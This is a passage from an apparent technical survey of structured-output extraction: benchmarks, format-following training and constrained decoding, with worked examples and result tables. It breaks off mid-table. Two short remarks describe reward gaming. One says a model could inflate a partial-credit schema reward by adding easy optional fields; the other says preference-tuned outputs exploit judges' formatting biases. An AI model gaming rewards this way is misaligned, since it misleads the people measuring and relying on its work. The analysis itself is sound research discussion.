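Of 210 attempts, 107 produced valid output. Ferguson and colleagues report that 4.6% of fields passed when invalid outputs were included, and 72.9% when only valid outputs were scored. They warn against treating the second figure as the accuracy models could achieve if their formatting were fixed, because the valid outputs came mostly from easier documents. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid outputs, 80.4%, but only 13 of its 35 outputs were valid, and 10 of those were for loan agreements, the easiest documents.

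The two percentages also seem to count fields differently. By the paper's counts, the 107 valid outputs cover 1,874 schema fields. The 844 fields that passed are 45% of these, well below 72.9%.

A similar problem affects the sports results, where 27 of 30 outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues explain that their scoring penalises structural differences in the nested lists of athletes even when most of the values are right. The 12.5% pass rate therefore doesn't show that seven in eight values were wrong.

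Some later systems can fill large schemas. An unrelated benchmark also named *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields. Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, returned an output for all 35 and scored 90.3%. The open model Qwen3.6 35B did the same with one call per document and scored 87.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of them and scored 0. These documents differ from the financial reports in the earlier test, so the results do not show that systems can now pass that test.

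### Right values and right documents

The newest results show a large gap between values and whole documents. In November 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, tested 18 systems on 100 artificial documents that they had designed to be hard. They score each document by

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{M + G}$$

where $C$ is the number of correct values, $M$ the number the system returned and $G$ the number in the reference. Extra values therefore lower the score as well as missing ones. Codex with GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 96.3%, but got only 59 documents wholly right. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 93.1% and got 61 wholly right.

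The documents contain about 1,400 values on average. If errors were independent, a system with 96% of values right would almost never get a document of that size entirely right. The errors must therefore cluster. For example, one document is a report of share holdings followed by several amendments, and according to a note, one type of amendment replaces all the earlier tables. A system that overlooks the last amendment of this type gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong from that one mistake.

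The time limit also affects the scores, because late answers count as failures. With a limit of 30 minutes instead of three hours, Claude's average would have fallen to 75.4% and its count of perfect documents to 51. Each system ran only once per document, so Claude's lead of two perfect documents over Codex could be chance. LlamaIndex produced both this benchmark and the July one, and it sells an extraction product that was tested in both. The product ranked first in July and third by perfect documents in November.

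### Better structure, worse values

A change that prevents invalid output can make the values worse. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared five ways of requesting JSON by having 22 open models extract data from 995 messages, such as support tickets and sick-leave requests. Some put the schema and an example in the prompt, and some used a setting that enforces JSON in general or the specific schema during generation. The table totals the results across all models.

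| In the prompt | Enforced | Records wholly right | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about structure | JSON | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example | Nothing | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema and example | JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Nothing about structure | Schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
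| Schema and example | Schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Adding schema enforcement to the full prompt cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18, but wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of this increase comes from counting errors in outputs that previously failed to parse and so had no values to mark as wrong.

The values also got worse in some models when enforcement was added to the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 14B went from one failed output to none, but its entirely correct records fell from 433 to 364. For GPT-4o, included for comparison, records with an error rose from 473 to 555. Small models that often failed to produce JSON gained more from enforcement. Phi-3 3.8B got almost no records entirely correct with the prompt alone and 298 with enforcement.

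The best method therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters. Tenckhoff and colleagues award 10 points for a perfect record and subtract 1 for a wrong value, 2 for a missing one and 15 for a failed output. The prompt alone scored highest for 11 models and the prompt with enforcement for 8, so they rank the prompt alone first. Applying the same points to the totals in the table reverses the order, because a few small models account for most of the failures. The prompt with enforcement then gets 53,200 points and the prompt alone 34,026.

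An average can hide such failures, as their field score does. With the prompt alone, GPT-4o scored 0.96 on fields and Phi-3.5 3.8B scored 0.95, but on whole documents they scored 0.52 and 0.03. The Phi-3 family produced most of the failed outputs, so the field score of 0.95 probably excludes most of them.

### How values are matched

Scoring also requires a rule for when two values count as the same. Exact matching is simple and repeatable, but its results depend on how much the scorer normalizes the values first. In the July benchmark, Zhang and colleagues convert common date formats to a single format before comparing, so "March 28, 2019" matches "2019-03-28". They do not convert numbers written as text, so "1,000" does not match 1000.

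Numeric tolerance accepts small differences from the reference value. Ferguson and colleagues offer a margin of 0.1% for amounts, which suits a rounded sum of money. For the Eiffel Tower's height of 330 metres, it would accept 330.2 and reject the outdated 324. Years, counts and identifiers need exact matching. Applied to the year 1889, for example, a 0.1% margin is almost two years, so 1888 and 1890 would both pass.

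Text similarity gives credit for near matches, but it can score a false answer above a correct one. Singh and colleagues describe a model that gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the meeting had settled on "15 to 35 years". Their partial-credit formula, which compares shared words, gives this false answer 57%. Another model correctly wrote "First of December" for "December 1st" but scored only 40%.

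Comparing characters has the same weakness. Ferguson and colleagues' fuzzy setting accepts strings that are at least 80% alike, so a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit would pass at 90%. They address this by stating the matching rule for each field in the schema, with exact matching for identifiers, a margin for amounts and a language model's judgement for free text.

A model judge can recognise that "First of December" and "December 1st" are the same date, but it is prone to the same judging errors that affect citation scores. In *SCRIBES* (2025), scores from a model judge and from character matching showed similar trends across systems. This supports using character matching, which is cheaper to run, to rank systems, but it doesn't show whether either method scores a particular value correctly.

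To score a list, the scorer must also decide how to pair the model's items with the correct ones. Suppose an invoice has 20 different items and the model misses the first. If the scorer pairs items by position, as Singh and colleagues do, every later item is compared with the wrong one and the list scores close to 0. If it finds the best overall pairing, as Zhang and colleagues do, 19 of the 20 items match. Position matters for a ranking or a sequence of events, but an invoice is still correct if its items appear in a different order.

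Once the items are paired, precision and recall can show whether a list is wrong or incomplete. In the July benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall on documents of more than 50 pages, so most of the values it returned were right, but it left out most of the records.

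## Training a model to keep to a format

Format is easier to train than citation support because a program can check most format rules. Suppose a prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's height as JSON and nothing else, and a model could give either of these answers:

```
Answer A:
{"height_m": 330}

Answer B:
Here is the JSON you asked for:
{"height_m": 330}
```

A strict parser accepts a bare JSON object and rejects one with a friendly sentence in front of it. Instruction tuning makes the model more likely to use whichever form the example answers use. Preference training favours the form the judges like, and people reading in a chat window may well like the friendly sentence. Reinforcement learning can run the parser on every answer and reward only those it accepts, much as Ground-GRPO rewards the right tags.

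### IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the most popular test of whether models follow format rules. It has about 500 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can verify, such as to write more than 400 words or to mention a keyword at least three times. The instructions fall into 25 types.

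*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages the four IFEval scores. Two measure the share of instructions followed, and two measure the share of prompts in which every instruction is followed. If one prompt has one instruction, another has three, and the model misses one of the three, it scores 75% on instructions and 50% on prompts. Each measure has a strict and a loose version. The loose version removes the first or last line and some font marks before checking, so answer B would fail the strict check and pass the loose one.

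By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models had learned to follow format rules in general or only IFEval's 25. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new rules, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting on IFEval, but they also deliberately chose challenging rules, so difficulty must explain some of it.

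They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, with RLVR, rewarding it for each rule its answer followed. The table compares this model with earlier versions of Tülu 3. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's chat answers to a reference model's.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% |
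| Then DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Then Tülu's original RLVR | 82.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| DPO, then RLVR on format rules | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |

The format training used IFEval's rules and 29 new ones, but none from IFBench. The rise in the IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6% is therefore good evidence that the skill carries over to unfamiliar rules. The gains were uneven, however. Scores on IFBench's rules about words rose from 7% to 48%, while those on its counting rules rose only from 45% to 53%.

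Training on prompts with up to five or six rules worked best, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on some values of a rule did not fully transfer even to other values of the same rule. The researchers trained a model on sentence limits of 20 to 40 and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, with similarly separated ranges for other rules. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the tested ranges. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked as well as training on those values alone, and often better.

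The format training also made the chat answers worse, lowering the AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3%. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, a model trained this way tends to obey the rule but give a worse recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a preference reward to balance rule-following with answer quality. In an extreme case, they gave the same format training to a Qwen2.5 model that had only been through pre-training. It scored 87.8% on IFEval and 1.1% on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval score was so low because the model had no earlier chat training, but the results show that a model can follow format rules well and still give poor answers.

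*DIAL* (2026) takes another approach to this conflict by making the strength of an instruction adjustable. It combines the model's predictions with and without the instruction:

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary prompting, while lower values weaken the instruction and higher values strengthen it. A small add-on network learns to imitate these combined predictions at many strengths while the model's own weights stay fixed. Combining this network with prompting improved performance on verifiable instructions.

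### Instruction tuning for small models

Selecting better examples from general chat data does not seem to improve how well a model keeps to a format. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* tested several methods of selecting a high-quality subset. Training on the subsets improved knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave the best IFEval scores. The paper's explanation is that following instructions depends more on how many kinds of instruction the data covers than on the quality of each example.

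Training on examples of the exact task can help a lot. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (*ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, 2026) collected 93,695 real requests to extract data from web pages, each with a schema. They had GPT-5-nano answer a subset of these again, discarded answers that broke the schema, and trained Qwen3 1.7B on the rest. The next table compares the trained model with the untuned one and a much larger model. The reference answers also came from GPT-5-nano.

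| Measure | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B, tuned | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 95.4% | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Schema compliance | 79.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Right field names (F1) | 73.4% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Extra fields per output | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Value score (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Tuning brought the small model close to the large one on fields and schema compliance but barely changed how often its JSON parsed. The value score rose by 19 points but remained below 0.5. The score includes partial credit for text that overlaps with GPT-5-nano's, so it does not measure the share of correct values, and some of the gain may come from imitating GPT-5-nano's wording.

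The filter partly explains the difference between form and content. Every training example satisfied its schema, but nobody had checked the values. When three of the authors later compared 100 test examples with the original pages, they had to change 272 of GPT-5-nano's 858 values, or 32%. Instruction tuning teaches the model to imitate such errors along with the correct form.

On these 100 corrected examples, the tuned model had 90% schema compliance and a value score of 0.45, while GPT-5-nano had 100% and 0.64. Brach and colleagues did not test the untuned model on them, so it is unknown how much tuning improved the values. Some examples in the larger test share pages with the training data, but none of these 100 do. Compliance was similar on both tests, which suggests that memorised pages did not inflate the 91.7% much. Three of the four authors co-founded or work for the company whose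 software collected the data.

### Echoing the schema

Small models can also return the schema instead of filling it in. In *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), a test on 1,777 filled-in US government forms, this fault took two forms. For the Eiffel Tower, they would look like this:

```
Schema copied:
{"type": "object", "properties": {"height_m": {"type": "integer"}}}

Value placed inside the schema:
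{"type": "object", "properties": {"height_m": 330}}
```

Both are valid JSON. They can also pass schema validation if the schema has no required fields and allows extra ones, so counting valid outputs could miss the fault.

Tuning a model for extraction can stop it from echoing the schema. Qwen2-VL 2B got 9.7% of fields right, while NuExtract 2.0, a tuned version of it, got 90.8% and never echoed the schema. But NuExtract also used its own prompt format, and another family of small models that received a blank template instead of a schema also showed no echoing, so the prompt may account for some of the 81-point difference.

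Changing the schema can fix much of the fault without training. The usual trigger was `$defs`, a section of a schema that defines a structure once so that several fields can refer to it. In the affected models, 2% to 3% of outputs had this kind of fault with flat schemas, compared with 68% to 69% with schemas that used `$defs`. Qwen3-VL 2B could already read the forms. Its accuracy on these documents rose from 27.4% to 91.8% when Barzelay and colleagues replaced each reference to a definition with the definition itself.

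### Preference training and the look of an answer

Human and model judges often favour formatting for its own sake. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis. Adding less than 1% of biased data was enough to give a reward model a strong bias. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers exploited such biases, as did repeated rounds of DPO, because changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content. The added formatting can break output meant for a program, though it is harmless in a chat.

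General preference data may do little for explicit format rules. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, compared DPO with three variants, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The percentages correspond to these numbers of IFEval prompts passed under the strict check, out of 541:

| Training | Prompts passed | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 175 | 32.4% | 39.6% |
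| SimPO | 183 | 33.8% | 42.8% |
| DPO | 184 | 34.0% | 40.7% |
| R-DPO | 187 | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| CPO | 190 | 35.1% | 44.0% |

CPO, the paper's own method, came first, which Yang and colleagues take as confirmation that it also improves instruction following. But the four methods differ by at most seven of the 541 prompts. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, or 11 prompts, and the paper gives no error bars for this test. The starting score is also very low for IFEval, so these figures are best compared only with one another.

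DPO raised the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.2% to 24.6%, so judges preferred its answers more often, even though they followed only slightly more of the format rules. The gap between the strict and loose scores was 7 points before training and 7 to 9 points afterwards. Preference training therefore did not reduce the number of answers that failed only because of an extra line or some font marks.

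Preference training can target format if a program chooses the pairs of answers. Pyatkin and colleagues made such pairs by sampling answers from five models and matching an answer that followed every rule in the prompt with one that broke at least one rule. With up to five rules per prompt, only 6% to 26% of each model's answers followed them all.

In one small study, a model added fewer unrequested headings, bullet points and other Markdown features after instruction and preference training than before it. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays of about 1,000 words before this training and ten after. The first ten essays contained 28 Markdown features (headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists), and the second ten contained 5. The model may have learned this habit from pre-training on web text full of Markdown, and the later training may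 have reduced it.

Ten essays can show very little about this, because one essay with a long list could supply most of the 28 features. In another part of the same study, the trained version wrote ten essays to the same kind of prompt and used 1.9 features per 1,000 words, compared with 0.5 here. The two runs used different software, but a difference that large makes the comparison with the untrained version, which used 3.4, hard to trust. Llama was also the only model family tested both before and after training.

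The study's evidence on prompting is stronger. Freeburg told twelve trained models to write plain prose without Markdown. Eleven used none, and the twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5, used about one Markdown feature per 1,000 words. For a simple rule like this, an instruction in the prompt may be enough.

### Reinforcement learning on science problems

Training on one kind of rule might improve a model's discipline with others. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciIF*, trained Qwen3-8B on 910 science problems with requirements such as stating assumptions and giving units. None of the requirements concerned layout. After instruction tuning on the solutions, the model went through reinforcement learning with the reward

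$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{requirements}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

where the first part is a weighted share of the requirements that a verifier found satisfied, and the second is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The model passed 450 of 541 prompts (83.2%) on IFEval's strict check, up from 435 (80.4%). Instruction tuning alone had raised the pass rate to 81.7%, so reinforcement learning accounts for about half of the gain.

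The trained model passed 48 prompts that the original had failed. Most of these prompts had rules that extra text would break or that required close control of wording, such as length limits, forbidden words and banned punctuation. One prompt required a nappy advertisement entirely in JSON. The original model added an introduction and wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code block, while the trained model returned only the JSON.

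The trained model passed 48 prompts that the original had failed, but failed 33 that the original had passed, a net gain of 15. Su and colleagues analysed only the 48 gains, so the model may have got worse at following some kinds of instruction. If each of the 81 changed results had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

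### Partial credit from a schema validator

Rewarding only fully valid JSON works poorly when schemas are complicated, because a single missing comma makes the whole output invalid, and a group of samples that all fail teaches the model nothing. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give partial credit:

$$r = \frac{\text{correct tokens}}{\text{all tokens in the output}}$$

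If the output does not parse, the validator splits it at the error, pads it so that it can continue, and checks the remaining content. The method then compares each output's reward with the average of the other $K-1$ samples for the same prompt:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose four outputs of 50 tokens each have 45, 30, 30 and 15 correct tokens. All four are invalid, so a pass-or-fail reward would give each of them 0. Partial credit gives them rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and their advantages are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, so training can reinforce the best of the four even though it is invalid. The full method also adds a score from a reward model that is trained alongside the language model.

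One weakness of this formula is that it penalizes the same number of errors less in longer outputs. Five wrong tokens reduce the reward by 10% in a 50-token output but only 1% in a 500-token one, so a model could raise its reward by adding optional fields that are easy to get right.

Lu and colleagues gathered about 40,000 schemas from the web and kept 3,746 for testing. The tests cover complicated schemas, fields with special rules written in words, and strings whose special characters need backslashes. The table gives the share of outputs that passed.

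| Model | Complicated schemas | Special rules | Special characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 33.1% | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| With instruction tuning | 74.6% | 46.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| With schema reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 61.6% | 37.1% | 61.1% |

Reinforcement learning clearly did better than instruction tuning, but the training material also differed. The researchers could not obtain enough valid example outputs for the complicated schemas, and reinforcement learning needs none because the model writes its own attempts. Reinforcement learning also encouraged the model to reason in comments inside the JSON, which the validator ignores. That may have helped, but a standard JSON parser rejects comments, so a program would have to remove them before parsing the output.

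These tests supply no source document, so any value that fits the schema and the special rules passes. A separate test with mathematics problems checks the content. When the 8-billion-parameter model answered in JSON, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 85.6% before training, 63.8% after instruction tuning and 88.0% after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.4% to 58.0%.

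### Rare failures and unfamiliar schemas

Training changes token probabilities but never reduces any to exactly zero, so it cannot guarantee that the next output will be valid. Small failure rates also add up. The tuned Qwen3 1.7B complied with the format 91.7% of the time, and at that rate a task that needs five valid outputs succeeds only 65% of the time.

Retrying after an invalid output helps less than it would if failures were independent, in which case a second attempt would leave fewer than 1% of outputs invalid. Failures cluster on difficult schemas, so a model that fails on a schema once is likely to fail on it again. In Brach and colleagues' test, the tuned model complied with 95.5% of the simplest schemas and 71.9% of the most complex, though there were only 32 of the most complex.

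High compliance on familiar schemas is also weak evidence that a model will comply with new ones. Lu and colleagues' best model still failed a fifth of its tests, even though the test schemas came from the same collection as the training schemas. The `$defs` result shows that whether a small model fills in the same schema can depend on how the schema is written. Anyone who tunes a model for a particular system should therefore test it on schemas written by people who did not help make the training data.

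Training is still worth doing because it can teach things that a schema does not express. A schema can require text in a field, but to follow an instruction such as "encode these three words in base64", the model must work out what that text should be. Training more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's success on rules of this kind. It also taught Qwen3 1.7B which fields to include, bringing it nearly level with a model many times its size on that task. A tuned model can be combined with a grammar that blocks invalid tokens, and the grammar will have less to correct if the model already tends to write the right structure.

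## Constrained decoding: what it guarantees and what it distorts

Training makes valid output likely, and constrained decoding can guarantee it by blocking every token that would break the schema. The model doesn't change, so it gets no better at producing correct values.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compile the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output.
2. Track the parser state, which is the point in the grammar that the text so far has reached.
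3. Mask every token that the grammar does not allow next by setting its probability to 0.
4. Renormalise the remaining probabilities by dividing them by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. Sample a token, add it to the text and return to step 2.

The first step happens once per schema and the others once per token. In symbols, if $\pi$ is the model's own probability, the probability after masking is

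$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[y_t \in A_t]}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{a \in A_t} \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of allowed tokens, those after which the text can still be completed as a valid output. The sum $\alpha_t$ is the total probability the model gave them. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker et al., 2026) calls this sum the feasible mass. When it is low, the model would probably have written something the schema forbids.

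Developers often combine constrained decoding with training. When OpenAI announced its Structured Outputs feature in August 2024, it reported that on its own test of complicated schemas, GPT-4o complied 93% of the time with training alone and 100% with training plus constraints. Both scores measure whether the output matched the schema, not whether the values in it were correct.

### A two-field object, token by token

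Suppose the schema requires `height_m`, a whole number, followed by `source`, which must be 1, 2 or 3. To keep the trace short, assume the grammar also fixes the spaces.

| Text so far | What the grammar allows next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"height_m": ` |
| `{"height_m": ` | a digit or a minus sign |
| `{"height_m": 330` | another digit or a comma |
| `{"height_m": 330, ` | `"source": ` |
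| `{"height_m": 330, "source": ` | 1, 2 or 3 |
| `{"height_m": 330, "source": 2` | `}` |
| the complete object | the end of the answer |

The first mask rules out an introduction such as "Here is the JSON". After that, the model has a real choice only in the two values. The grammar, like a schema validator, checks the format of those values but not whether they are correct.

The model may write `"height_m"` in several pieces, because its tokens rarely match the units of the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how decoding tools deal with this. The parser moves on only when a unit is complete, while a second component, the lexer, tracks the unfinished unit character by character. After `"hei`, the parser has not moved, but the lexer has ruled out everything except `ght_m"`.

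The method also assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so tokens that are each valid can form an invalid combination. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but a model that picks each character separately can produce "..".

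Their algorithm instead samples all positions jointly from the valid combinations. On a test of calling software functions, it raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always picked its most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. The algorithm works only for constraints that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can express.

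### When the schema leaves out the likeliest answer

Suppose the question is whether a contract allows early termination. The model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "unknown", 0.25 to "yes" and 0.15 to "no", but the schema allows only "yes" or "no". These two answers have a combined probability of 0.40, so renormalisation raises "yes" to 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and "no" to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375.

The mask preserves the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it favours neither, but it hides the fact that the model would most likely have answered "unknown". A program receives the same "yes" as it would if the model had given "yes" a probability of 99%. A better sampling method would not help, because 62.5% is the correct probability for "yes" among the permitted answers. Adding "unknown" to the schema fixes the problem.

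### When a legal opening rarely leads to a valid answer

A second distortion arises because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the schema allows only "The Louvre" and "Eiffel Tower" in a landmark field. The model is about to write "The Eiffel Tower", which is not on the list.

| Opening | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Valid answers, as a share of all answers | Share with masking | Share it deserves |
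|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The" | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| B: "Eiffel" | 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 10% | 91% |

Both openings are legal, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities, and the model generates "The" 90% of the time. After "The", the mask blocks "Eiffel" and leaves "Louvre" as the only legal continuation. As a result, 90% of the answers name the wrong landmark, even though they all satisfy the schema.

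The last column shows what would happen if the model answered freely and a program threw away the invalid answers. "Eiffel Tower" would make up 9 of every 9.9 valid answers, or 91%. With masking, always choosing the most probable token would make the result worse, because the model would write "The Louvre" every time.

Özgü and colleagues give a formal example. A grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1, 17 strings in all, and the model assigns every string the same probability. Each accepted string should therefore appear 1/17 of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

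Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for the last column. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, it weights each token by its expected future grammaticality $c$, the probability that the model would go on to finish a valid output if left alone:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{valid}) \propto \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot c(y_{\leq t})$$

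For "The", the product is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, and for "Eiffel" it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Dividing each product by their sum gives the 9% and 91% in the table.

Computing $c$ exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with overestimates of $c$ and lowers them as it samples. Generating "The Louvre" reveals that 99% of the probability after "The" goes to blocked text, so ASAp reduces the weight of "The" for the next sample. The first sample is therefore no better than with plain masking.

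The sampling is also slow. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking, and their averages imply that its outputs were still about twice as far from the target distribution. Their method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. They generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model, record which ones parse, and train a small classifier to predict $c$ from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token.

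SHIM took at most 25% longer than masking and came four to five times closer to the model's own distribution. But the tests covered only logical formulas and database queries, and a wrong answer can be more likely than the right one under that distribution.

Many systems speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a standard class of these systems still samples from the distorted distribution when they use a grammar mask. It also gives an exact correction for simple classes of grammar.

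### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

Researchers disagree about how much these distortions reduce accuracy, especially on multi-step reasoning tasks. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared three degrees of restriction: a JSON mode, a prompt that asks for a format, and a free-form answer converted to the format in a second step. Stricter formats tended to hurt reasoning, while converting a free-form answer worked about as well as leaving it unconverted. On a medical diagnosis task, however, JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash much more accurate, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

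Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, later pointed out errors in the prompts. The instructions for one task referred to "four choices" but listed seven, from A to G. Some example questions were unrelated to the task, and the wording of the format instructions varied between tasks. Nguyen and colleagues mostly reused the original prompts to keep their results comparable, so they do not show how much these errors affected the results. In their own tests of newer models, constrained decoding still did worse than letting the model reason freely first.

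*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The paper's own results suggest that the effect depends on the model, because the same prompting technique can be neutral for a strong model and severely harmful for a weak one.

In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that the harm is real. They proved that a model confined to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only a limited class of problems. Their method, CRANE, therefore lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between special delimiters.

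Nguyen and colleagues object that CRANE still constrains part of the reasoning. In symbolic mathematics, its grammar did not include the function `round()`, so models could not use it when a problem called for it, and they misused `int()`, which the grammar allowed. Nguyen and colleagues report that their own method improves on CRANE by up to 32%. But they graded their method's answers by hand and took CRANE's scores from the earlier paper, so part of the difference could come from the grading.

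### Is the prompt or the mask to blame?

A structured answer differs from a free one because the prompt asks for a format and the mask enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of each on accuracy in six open models, using mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a grammar also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the prompt.

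Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and reached the opposite conclusion. The last column of the table gives the results of their own method, which starts with a free draft.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced | Draft first, then enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
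| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Here the prompt cost at most 5 points, and the mask cost another 9 to 28.

The choice of task explains a little of the disagreement. On mathematics in JSON alone, the prompt lowered the scores of Lee and colleagues' six models by an average of 6.6 points, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. The mask matters more there than in the overall average, but still far less than in the table. The models also differ, and most of Lee and colleagues' are newer.

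Scoring could account for more of it. Lee and colleagues noticed that automatic comparison marked correct mathematical answers wrong when the format changed how they were written, so they had a language model judge whether answers were equivalent. This reduced the measured loss. If Reddy and colleagues used a stricter comparison, it would have counted some correct JSON answers as wrong. Scoring the same outputs with both methods would show whether this happened.

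Some newer closed models lose little or no accuracy when a format is enforced. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better in enforced JSON than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano also did well in JSON, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when Lee and colleagues enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. Requesting XML without enforcing it lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, so the mask clearly caused most of the drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output covered only JSON.

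### Reasoning first, structure second

The remedies from 2026 let the model reason before the constraint starts. Lee and colleagues compared two simple versions with answering directly in the required format. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad first significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 11. Letting it answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in 2, but used about twice as many tokens. The average gain was 9.2 points with the scratchpad and 6.8 with the second call.

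Commercial services can build in the first approach. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Structured outputs*, its service applies the grammar to the final answer but not to the model's thinking.

In-Writing, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then uses a grammar to force it to write a JSON object with the final answer. This requires no scratchpad or second call. The token with which the model would normally end its answer is a better trigger than an opening brace. Models also use braces while reasoning, so on school mathematics problems the brace trigger cut the reasoning short and reduced accuracy by over 30%.

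The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with no examples in the prompt. In the second task, the model joins the last letters of several words, and in the third, it tracks objects as people swap them.

| Method | School mathematics | Last letters | Swapped objects |
|---|---|---|---|
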